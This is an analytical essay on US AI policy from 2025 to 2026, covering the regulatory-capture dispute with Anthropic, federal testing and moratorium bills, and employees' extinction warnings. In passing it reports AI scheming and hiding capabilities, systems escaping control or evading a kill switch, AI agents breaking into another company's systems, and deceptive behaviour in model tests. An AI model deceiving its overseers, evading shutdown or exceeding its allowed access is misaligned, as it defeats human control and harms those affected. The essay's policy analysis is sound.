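On 14 October 2025, two weeks after California enacted SB 53, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

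He was responding to Clark's essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". According to *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025), Clark wrote in the essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Altman had told senators in 2023 to think of GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature. Clark wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

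The argument behind the accusation is that an AI company warns of catastrophe because it expects frightened legislators to pass rules that will hold back its rivals. Complying with those rules would cost a start-up a larger share of its income than it would cost an established laboratory, so some rivals would fall behind or never start. By this reasoning, lawmakers should stop treating such warnings as evidence.

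One group had made the same charge against SB 1047 in 2024, and Gary Marcus had warned the Senate about regulatory capture in 2023. But Marcus wanted Congress to create an agency and saw capture as a risk to avoid in designing it, while Sacks used the charge to discredit the people asking for rules.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic, according to Nolan's *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

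Amodei (2025) gave the fullest reply a week after the accusation, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that Anthropic had always preferred a uniform federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. The company had supported the law's exemption for businesses with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and had proposed an early version of it. He added that harming start-ups "makes no sense for us" because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers. He also listed the company's work for the government, including a defense agreement worth up to $200 million, and quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly.

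Amodei overstated SB 53's exemption when he wrote that the law applied only to the very largest companies. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents. But few start-ups train models large enough to be covered, so the error barely affects his main point.

### What the companies asked for

If the capture argument is right, a company that spreads fear should ask for rules that only large firms can afford. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal fits that prediction fairly well, even though he wanted lighter treatment for small developers. But OpenAI also lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act and opposed SB 1047, and by 2025 Altman opposed prior approval altogether. These positions count against the capture argument, because a company trying to keep out rivals would hardly have campaigned against the laws most likely to do so.

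In July 2025, Anthropic praised the administration's AI plan for supporting faster infrastructure building, and asked for strict export controls and transparency standards. Neither request is aimed at American start-ups, and a revenue exemption protects them. Sacks was wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for state legislation. The company opposed the early version of SB 1047, whose sponsors included an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, and Wiener based SB 53 on the report the governor had commissioned.

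A narrower suspicion remains, that Anthropic supports policies that also help its business. It told California legislators that SB 53 would require what it and other leading developers already did. Such a law costs Anthropic little, but costs more for a large competitor that has been less careful. Export controls could benefit the company too. Clark told Krishnamoorthi that every frontier company kept buying more computing power than it had planned to. Keeping Chinese buyers out of the market might leave more chips for American companies, besides slowing down Chinese competitors. Amodei answers that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. That is evidence of sincerity, but Anthropic could be sincere about these policies and still benefit from them.

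Leach's study of the Senate hearings offers little support for Sacks's accusation. If Leach identified the dominant themes correctly, companies influenced senators mainly through hope and rivalry with other countries, not fear, which weakened regulation. But the study left out lobbying, where a deliberate strategy would be easiest to find, so the accusation could still be true.

Even if Sacks was right that Anthropic had a selfish reason to speak, that would not settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning as easily as from a false one. The same reasoning applies to reassurance. Altman stood to gain from telling Cruz that requiring approval would be disastrous, and Sacks came from an industry that invests in start-ups.

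An executive's motive does matter when a lawmaker quotes the executive to prove that a risk exists, because the quotation persuades partly by seeming to go against the speaker's interest. The charge of capture is weaker against a test result if outsiders can repeat the test. It hardly applies to a promise, since a company that promised outside testing for selfish reasons has still promised it.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill

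On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would have the Department of Energy test the most advanced AI systems instead of relying on the companies' word.

The bill begins with a sense of Congress that AI presents "both opportunities and significant risks" to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labor markets. The clause adds that, as AI approaches human-level abilities, the country must set up a testing program "to generate data-driven options for managing emerging risks". The clause cites no executive, open letter or expert report. Blumenthal had quoted Altman's warnings in two hearings, but his first bill with Hawley on testing frontier models uses none of them.

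Its operative sections are much stronger than that mild opening suggests. They cover any system trained with more than 10^26 calculations, the same threshold as in SB 53. The developer must take part in the program and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model). Nobody may deploy such a system or release it as open source without complying. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no upper limit, whereas the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

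Developers must participate in the program before deploying a system, but no section requires the system to pass a test or gives the department explicit power to refuse a release because of a bad result. The burden of proof therefore shifts only partly to the developer, who must open the system to inspection but need not show that it is safe. This is weaker than the licensing that the two senators proposed in 2023 and the prior approval that Altman condemned. In practice, though, a slow program could hold up a release almost as effectively as a license requirement, because the bill sets no time limit on testing and does not specify whether a developer must wait for the outcome.

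The bill would require the program to start within 90 days of enactment and offer "standardized and classified testing". Its staff would try to break a model's safeguards at least as skillfully as real attackers, and would estimate how likely the model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The bill's list of such incidents begins with loss of control and weaponization by an adversary, the two dangers for which Beall had requested classified testing three months earlier. The list also includes scheming, in which a system deceives the people who run it, for example by hiding what it can do.

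Some of these definitions are very broad. A system counts as out of control if it "behaves contrary to its instruction" or operates beyond the scope its designers intended, which describes many ordinary software faults. Superintelligence is defined as having the potential to change itself in ways that could escape human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity". The sponsors thus included the danger in the definition, although the program is supposed to find out, among other things, whether such a system would be dangerous.

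The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The program would also help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. If superintelligence seemed likely, the program would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

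Critics of SB 1047 called the dangers it addressed hypothetical, and S. 2938 would fund measurements that could show whether they were. Sacks's charge is also harder to make against this bill, because federal testers would produce the evidence. The testers would still depend on the young science that Amodei had warned Blumenthal's subcommittee about in 2023, and 90 days is a short time to build a reliable test for scheming.

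The bill went to the Commerce Committee, where Cruz was chairman.

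## A bill whose findings are quotations: the data center moratorium of March 2026

On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It went to the same committee as S. 2938, the testing bill, which contains no quotations. Sanders's bill opens with findings that consist almost entirely of statements about AI by executives and scientists. It would stop the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes laws that, among other things, require AI products to get government approval before release.

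Sanders named AI executives in the text of his bill, whereas the sponsors of SB 1047, SB 53 and S. 2938 had kept executives' names out of theirs.

### The two lists

The findings have sixteen entries, twelve of which quote someone directly. The drafters introduced a list of ten entries by stating that experts and industry leaders "have warned about catastrophic consequences" from unchecked AI, and a list of the other six by stating that experts and company heads have called for "regulation and reasonable pauses". They gave no dates for the statements in the first list, and the only source they named in either list is the pause letter.

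| Entry | Speaker and role | Subject | Original source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(A) | Elon Musk, head of xAI | Jobs; AI as a "demon" | Post on X, 2025; talk at MIT, 2014 |
| 1(B) | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Jobs; whether society is ready for powerful AI | Jobs forecast: not given in the bill; second quotation: essay, 26 January 2026 |
| 1(C) | Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | Size and speed of economic change | Not given in the bill |
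| 1(D) | Jeff Bezos, founder of Amazon | Jobs (a reported plan, no quotation) | Not given in the bill |
| 1(E) | Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft | Jobs | Not given in the bill |
| 1(F) | Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI | Jobs | Not given in the bill |
| 1(G) | Jim Farley, head of Ford | Jobs | Not given in the bill |
| 1(H) | Larry Ellison, founder of Oracle | Surveillance | Meeting with financial analysts, September 2024 |
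| 1(I) | Geoffrey Hinton, AI scientist | Extinction | Not given in the bill |
| 1(J) | Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta | A data center (no quotation) | None |
| 2(A) | Elon Musk | Lack of oversight; a wish to slow down | 2018; podcast, 10 December 2025 |
| 2(B) | Demis Hassabis | A pause, if others pause | Interview at Davos, January 2026 |
| 2(C) | Dario Amodei | A slowdown, if others slow down | Podcast, 12 February 2026 |
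| 2(D) | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Coordination and global regulation | OpenAI post, May 2023, for the first of two quotations |
| 2(E) | Signers of the pause letter | Propaganda, jobs, loss of control | Open letter, March 2023 |
| 2(F) | Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others | Superintelligence | Open statement, 2025 |

Seven of the ten supposed warnings of catastrophe are wholly or partly about jobs or economic change. The speakers disagree about the timing. Suleyman expects AI to take over most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, Amodei expects half of entry-level white-collar jobs to disappear within one to five years, and Farley expects half of all white-collar jobs to disappear within a decade. Hassabis said in a January interview that he expected job displacement to take "a lot longer" than Amodei did, according to Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial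 Age* (2026), a brief web summary of the interview.

The entry on Zuckerberg contains no warning. It describes a data center in Louisiana that is the size of Manhattan and will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

Only three entries in the first list express a fear that AI itself will get out of hand or arrive before people can handle it: Musk's remark about a demon, Amodei's doubts about society's maturity, and Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe people out. Hinton's is the only probability of extinction in the bill. His opinion deserves attention because he is one of the field's leading scientists, but he does not head an AI company, so his estimate is not an admission by the industry.

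The drafters did not use the 2023 extinction statement, which would have served that purpose better. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman, all of whom the bill quotes or paraphrases, signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. The drafters also left out Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity's existence, which Senator Blumenthal had read to him. They did include the personal wealth of five men, from $101 billion for Gates to $826.6 billion for Musk. Those figures suggest that the drafters were at least as concerned with who would profit from AI as with whether it would kill people.

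### Sanders's speech in February

Much of the first list comes from a speech Sanders gave in the Senate on 25 February, printed in the Congressional Record (2026). He asked what would happen to working people during the AI revolution and answered with the words of its "owners" and "leaders". He quoted Musk, Gates and Suleyman on jobs. He also quoted Amodei's description of AI as "a general labor substitute for humans", and a phrase from OpenAI's charter about systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sanders said the company's mission was to build such systems. In the charter, the phrase defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI says it will try to build AGI, but its stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

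The charter is stronger evidence than most of the quotations in the bill, because it states what OpenAI is trying to do instead of predicting what might happen. Sanders also cited a Stanford study that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. The bill includes neither the charter nor the study, and none of its findings reports a measured effect of AI on anyone.

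Sanders acknowledged that the industry's leaders might be exaggerating or wrong about details, but thought people should listen carefully to them. Hassabis had claimed that the AI revolution will be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster, and Sanders mistakenly multiplied the two numbers and said the impact would be 100 times as great. Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would make the pace of change 100 times greater, but the total change would be only ten times as large.

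He also raised extinction, without quoting an executive. He said that "very knowledgeable people" feared an AI that escaped human control, and that Hinton and other experts had told him there was a real chance of it. In the speech he cited executives on jobs and scientists on loss of control, which roughly matched what each group had said.

The bill counts two different dangers as catastrophes, the loss of half of all entry-level office jobs in five years and an AI that nobody can shut down. The job losses could be a catastrophe for the people who held those jobs, but the two dangers call for different laws. A reader of the findings could easily think that ten people had warned of the same thing.

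### Musk, Ellison and Amodei in context

Musk's line about jobs was a reply to a post on X about Amazon's plans to automate its work. The drafters ended the sentence at "Working will be optional", but according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, it went on to compare work to growing your own vegetables instead of buying them. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk made the same prediction that November, when he likened optional work to playing sports or a video game. Musk was describing leisure, though Sanders is entitled to find the prospect alarming, and he had asked in his speech how people without an income would feed their families. But he should have presented the danger as his own conclusion from Musk's forecast.

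The drafters made the opposite mistake with the "demon" quotation, leaving out words that would have helped them. The bill quotes only Musk's image of a man summoning a demon he can't control. Just before using that metaphor, he told students at MIT that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favor regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international. CSER, a research center at Cambridge that studies such threats, published the longer passage.

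The entry on Ellison is the least accurate. According to the entry, he "said that there will be an artificial intelligence-powered surveillance state". The phrase "surveillance state" comes from the headline of Hetzner (2024), *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*. Ellison did say that citizens would be "on their best behavior" because of constant recording, but he was speaking to financial analysts about a business opportunity for Oracle. He had just said the same of the police, and Slashdot reports that he thought AI monitoring of officers could prevent abuses of power and save lives.

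Ellison's enthusiasm arguably makes the remark more worrying, and a lawmaker could fairly use it to argue for a privacy law, because it shows what a company hopes to sell. But it is not a warning, and an opponent who looked up the original would have good reason to distrust the other entries.

The bill accurately quotes Amodei's warning about "almost unimaginable power" but none of the remedies in the essay it comes from, *The Adolescence of Technology*. In the preceding sentence, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called humanity's coming test "both turbulent and inevitable", which does not sound like an argument for stopping. He also criticized AI "doomerism" in the essay, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). The headline of Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*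 (2026) recommends the essay "more for his remedies than his warnings".

### Slowing down if everyone else does

The second list matters more to the case for a moratorium, because it is supposed to show that the industry's leaders want a pause. Its two most recent statements from heads of leading laboratories are conditional.

At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so," he answered, and talked about scientists from around the world working together on the last steps to artificial general intelligence. He added that even if the whole West paused, "it's no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces these remarks from a newsletter by the journalist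 Robert Wright.

Amodei made his remark on a New York Times podcast, transcribed in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I.: ‘We Don’t Know if the Models Are Conscious’* (2026). The host, Ross Douthat, asked about a five-year slowdown that the United States and China would both agree to. Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying to do that", even if his own company had to slow down. He said both countries would have to be able to enforce the slowdown, and there would have to be a way to verify it. He thought a worldwide treaty against using AI to make biological weapons was possible. He would support proposing an agreement that nobody would build the next most powerful model, but he said "it's not going to happen", because the commercial and military stakes were too high.

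These conditions are central to what Hassabis and Amodei meant. Both men can prefer a world where everyone slows down to one where everyone races, and still think that slowing down alone is the worst of the three options. Amodei said something close to this in an interview with ChinaTalk, where he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

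The drafters kept the main condition in both entries, and so did the press release for the bill, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. But they left it out of the sentence that introduces the list, which states that the heads of the major companies "have called for" reasonable pauses. Hassabis and Amodei were answering interviewers' hypothetical questions, so anyone who repeats only the introduction presents their conditional answers as a demand.

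Conditional support also commits the speaker to little. Wright pointed out that safety advocates had applauded Hassabis for something easy to say, since nobody expected his rivals to agree. Amodei made the same complaint about Chinese officials who say that AI is dangerous and everyone should slow down. So these remarks are weak evidence that either company would accept a real pause. A government trying to negotiate one could still use them, by asking both men to support a specific treaty and seeing whether they did.

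Musk attached a different condition, saying in December 2025 that he would certainly slow down AI and robotics if he could, "but I can't", according to a transcript in The Singju Post's *Doge, AI, Mars, and the Future of Humanity* (2025). The bill keeps "if he could" but omits "but I can't". He was regretting a race he thought he could not stop, though as the head of xAI he could at least have slowed his own company. Two months later he said the United States was "1,000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots, and that the country needed enough time to build them, Fortune (2026) reported. His 2018 complaint that AI had no regulatory oversight is a much clearer call for regulation.

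The bill's entry on Altman is out of date. It gives the year of his earlier words but doesn't mention that he later changed his mind. In the first quotation, he asks for "some degree of coordination" among the leading developers of superintelligence. The phrase comes from a post in which OpenAI's leaders also floated a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability, which would have been more useful to quote in a bill about slowing down. By March 2026, Altman had told the Senate Commerce Committee, which now had Sanders's bill, that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

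The last entry is the only recent one that calls for a halt without waiting for other countries. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, issued the statement in 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause letter, which asked for a pause of at least six months, the statement sets no period and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the technology.

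Like the statement, S. 4214 proposes a ban with conditions for lifting it. But Sanders's bill covers data centers, while the statement is about superintelligence, which a separate bill later in 2026 would ban directly. The only signers S. 4214 names are Hinton and Bengio, who are scientists, and it mentions the others only as "technology leaders", so the statement adds little evidence of what company heads want.

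### From the findings to a moratorium

The bill forbids anyone to start or continue building or upgrading an AI data center. The definition covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling. The moratorium lasts until Congress enacts one or more laws that meet three sets of conditions and expressly end it.

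The first condition is that the federal government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". The second is that workers must share in the gains from AI, with policies to prevent job losses. The third is that data centers must not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, must have local consent, must receive no subsidies, and must create union jobs.

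Requiring approval before release would shift the burden of proof fully to the developer. This resembles the drug-style review that Gary Marcus recommended to the Senate in 2023. It goes further than the license Altman wanted at the time, which would have applied only above a capability threshold. S. 4214 does not define "AI products", so a future law could have to cover spam filters as well as frontier models.

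None of the sixteen entries proposes such a system. Two executives had suggested something close to it before Blumenthal's subcommittee. Altman asked for licensing, and Amodei said that new models should have to pass safety tests before public release. Either statement would have supported the first condition better than anything in the findings. The findings do quote the pause letter, but with an ellipsis in place of the passage where the signers put the burden of proof on developers.

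The quotations give even less support to a halt in construction. The pause letter comes closest, but its signers meant a moratorium on training the most powerful systems. Under S. 4214, companies could keep training and releasing new models in their existing data centers. Sanders presumably reasons that less computing power means slower progress, and that a building site is much easier to inspect than a training run. Both points are sensible, but the bill's findings don't include them.

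The second list supports measures weaker than the bill: a regulator, coordination among the leading developers, and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown that other countries would join and everyone could verify. The forecasts about jobs support policies for workers, which the bill demands but does not design. Lawmakers can still argue for a ban on construction that the people they quote oppose, but they can't claim those people asked for it. A ban would give companies a strong reason to want the missing laws passed.

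The bill would also do little to produce better evidence. It would require the secretary of energy to report every three months on eleven topics, including data centers' finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and wages, but none of the topics concerns what the AI models running there can do. S. 2938, by contrast, would have the government test the models' capabilities.

Hassabis later moved closer to the bill's first condition. Semafor reported that in July 2026 he called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch. Under his proposal, the leading laboratories would coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks. This is far more useful to a legislator than his answer at Davos because it is specific and near-term.

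### Objections, replies and the House version

The bill faced resistance from the start because the Trump administration supports rapid AI expansion, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. On the day of its introduction, Portuondo and Davidson (2026) wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill* that it was gaining support among progressives but was unlikely to advance in that Congress.

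The main substantive objection is that China would overtake a country that stopped by itself, an argument Amodei had already accepted. Sanders rejected the premise in his February speech, saying the United States should not race anyone to be the first to eliminate millions of jobs or "to build an AI that destroys the planet". He has a point if the danger is that any country's AI might escape control, since winning the race would protect nobody. His argument is a weaker answer to someone who mainly fears a hostile government with better AI.

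The bill's more practical response is a ban on exporting chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, describes this as a way to "promote global AI safety coordination". The ban at least addresses the condition that Hassabis and Amodei set. But it would take effect as soon as the bill became law, before the United States had any such laws itself. It would also apply to allies, because even the EU's AI Act does not require approval before release. The bill includes no way to verify what other countries do, and verification was Amodei's central requirement. Nor would the ban stop a country that has its own supply of chips.

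Another objection, an economic one, is that a moratorium would put some people out of work in the short run. In the podcast the bill quotes, Amodei said that building data centers takes many electricians and construction workers, though he admitted that the centers need few people once they are running. Sanders would reply that the industry's gains go mostly to its owners, and the bill would make union jobs a condition of building again.

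The sponsors and their allies rely on much more than the warnings. Sanders's office noted that more than 100 communities had already enacted moratoriums and that 12 states were considering them. Food & Water Watch's *Sanders/AOC AI Data Center Act is Desperately Needed as Energy Bills Skyrocket* (2026) supported the bill because of the cost of electricity. Someone who lives next to a new data center and has a rising power bill has reason to want a moratorium regardless of Hinton's views on extinction.

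Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat who had announced the bill with Sanders, introduced the House version in June 2026 as H.R. 9442. Its nine cosponsors were all Democrats, but they did not include Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which received the bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) repeats the findings in Sanders's bill. It gives the March figures for each billionaire's wealth "as of the date of introduction", although it was introduced in June.

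Ocasio-Cortez based her case mostly on present harms, including government surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills, though she also spoke of the "existential harm" AI poses to society. Sanders's press release had listed "the future of humanity" among the things AI products must not threaten, and the House bill keeps those words. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from her House office, ends the same list with "long-term economic and social stability" instead.

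## September to December 2026: insiders' extinction warnings reach Congress

In 2026 the heads and employees of the leading AI companies signed two more warnings. Both included a request to Washington, whereas the 2023 extinction statement had not called for any particular law. Then, in September, three people from Anthropic, none of them an executive, said publicly that AI might kill everyone, and dozens of members of Congress responded.

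### Two requests to Washington

Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, signed an open letter asking Congress to make suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA check orders against databases of dangerous sequences. Suppliers would also have to keep records so that investigators could trace suspicious buyers even when no single order looked alarming. According to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*, the signers saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers keeping biological weapons from bad actors would "meaningfully erode". They noted that AI systems already outperformed PhD-level virologists on highly technical laboratory questions, but conceded that the evidence was "genuinely mixed".

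This warning fits its remedy better than almost any earlier one. Even if AI supplies the missing knowledge, as Amodei told the Senate in 2023 it might, an attacker still needs the materials, and screening makes those harder to get. Lawmakers also had a matching bill, S. 3741, which would require the secretary of commerce to issue mandatory rules on DNA synthesis security. A weaker House bill, H.R. 3029, deals only with voluntary standards.

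But the new duties would fall on DNA suppliers, not AI developers, so the letter is poor evidence of how much regulation the signers would accept for themselves. One new signer was Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement.

The second request came on 28 July, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed it (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some were executives, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

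The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. They were especially concerned about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control.

They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option of one later, with a third party to support it. Amodei had said in February that a slowdown would need a way to verify it, and in the statement they asked the government to help create one. A lawmaker could fairly cite the statement to support funding for verification research, but not to support a moratorium, or even the immediate pacing agreement that the sponsors of three state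 AI laws requested five weeks later.

### A resignation and an estimate

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after four months. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance of that within the next decade above 10 percent. Reuters carried both remarks in a story that Geo News published as *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026).

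A third member of the company, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. According to Common Dreams, he added that they kept working on it because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and a belief that they were racing less responsible developers.

These statements came from employees rather than executives. An executive can change what the company does, and an executive's words may commit it to some extent. Coxon had left, and Hubinger and Marks could describe only their own views and those of the people around them. Coxon's sentence was about what other people believed, and four months at one company gave him limited evidence of what people across the industry believed. Hubinger's agreement makes the claim more credible, at least for Anthropic.

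Coxon and Hubinger were far more specific than the signers of the extinction statement, but they gave different timescales. Coxon's warning concerns this decade, which ends in about three years, while Hubinger's estimate covers the next ten years. A lawmaker who combined them into a 10 percent chance of extinction by 2030 would be citing a forecast that neither man made. Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgment, since there are no past cases from which to calculate such odds.

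Executives had given estimates too. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, noted that top leaders in the field also took the possibility of an AI apocalypse seriously, and linked to a 2025 article about Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly, which need not mean that everyone dies. Amodei's estimate would have been more useful to a lawmaker than Hubinger's because it was an admission by the head of a company, but the new statements got the attention.

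David Sacks had accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear for profit, and Walker mentions the related view that talk of doom is hype for the industry. That charge is hard to apply to Coxon. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that he gave up his shares when he left, at a time when some investors thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion once it went public. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the odds.

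Marks's explanation is more useful to a legislator than Hubinger's number. If developers keep working because they expect less careful rivals to overtake them, even a company that believes in the danger has a reason not to stop alone. A rule that binds every company removes that reason, at least within one country.

### What members of Congress did with the words

Few of the lawmakers who reacted to the warning proposed anything based on it. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote, "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously." Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to convene a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, another Arizona Democrat, suggested a bipartisan select committee.

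Ted Cruz's response was the most surprising, because in May 2025 he had led Altman to say that government approval of AI models would be "disastrous". Now, on the television program *The View*, he pointed to legislation on AI's "catastrophic risks", Geo News reported. Two other senators, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were already writing a bill on those risks. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test their models.

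Representative Ted Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement, promoted a bill that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". His Republican cosponsor, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, was more cautious and wrote that "we need AI to flourish". A shutdown requirement addresses the loss of control that worried the Anthropic employees, but it would help only if the system could not evade the switch, and part of their fear was that it could.

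Bernie Sanders made the most direct use of Coxon's statement. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that "the very people building this technology admit" it could threaten humanity's future, and that this was why he would soon introduce a ban on superintelligence. He accurately described Coxon's former colleagues, but his stated reason for the ban is less accurate, because he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. Casar called the situation an emergency and asked Congress to hold hearings and pass their bill.

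Some members were unconvinced. A senior Democrat on a House or Senate committee told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility, and said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." The same lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly because staff on other committees would then not need to learn about AI.

In 2023 Blumenthal had quoted Altman's own words to him at a hearing, where Altman had to answer under oath. Congress had few chances to do this in September 2026. Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise pointed out that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months, Common Dreams reported. The House planned to meet for only four more days before the November election. Members therefore used the warnings mostly on X, on television and in press releases, where nobody from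 the companies had to explain them.

Sanders arranged a private briefing on the dangers of AI for senators of both parties on 16 September. The speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the July breach. No one from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). The senators therefore could not ask a company why it kept building something that its own staff thought might kill them.

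### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar released their bill on 23 September. In March, with S. 4214, Sanders had tried to stop data center construction until Congress designed a system for approving AI products. The new bill sets up such a system and applies to the AI models themselves.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, which Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill defines in two ways. The first definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

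The word "match" would extend the ban to what most people call AGI, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on the day of the announcement that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, might already qualify as AGI. The published bill may be narrower. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's first definition as covering a system that "beats" human performance in most domains.

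The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. The summary gives no deadline for that, so delays in setting up the department would prolong the pause. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to presume that a model poses systemic risk, but it imposes duties rather than stopping development. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times as high.

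After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and obtain final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal included neither a pause nor a permanent ban. A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving it.

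Another provision concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. Casar presented this to reporters as a ban, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for. A strict ban might outlaw products already on sale, because developers had already reported deceptive behavior in tests of GPT-4 and had added safeguards to models whose biological risks they could not rule out.

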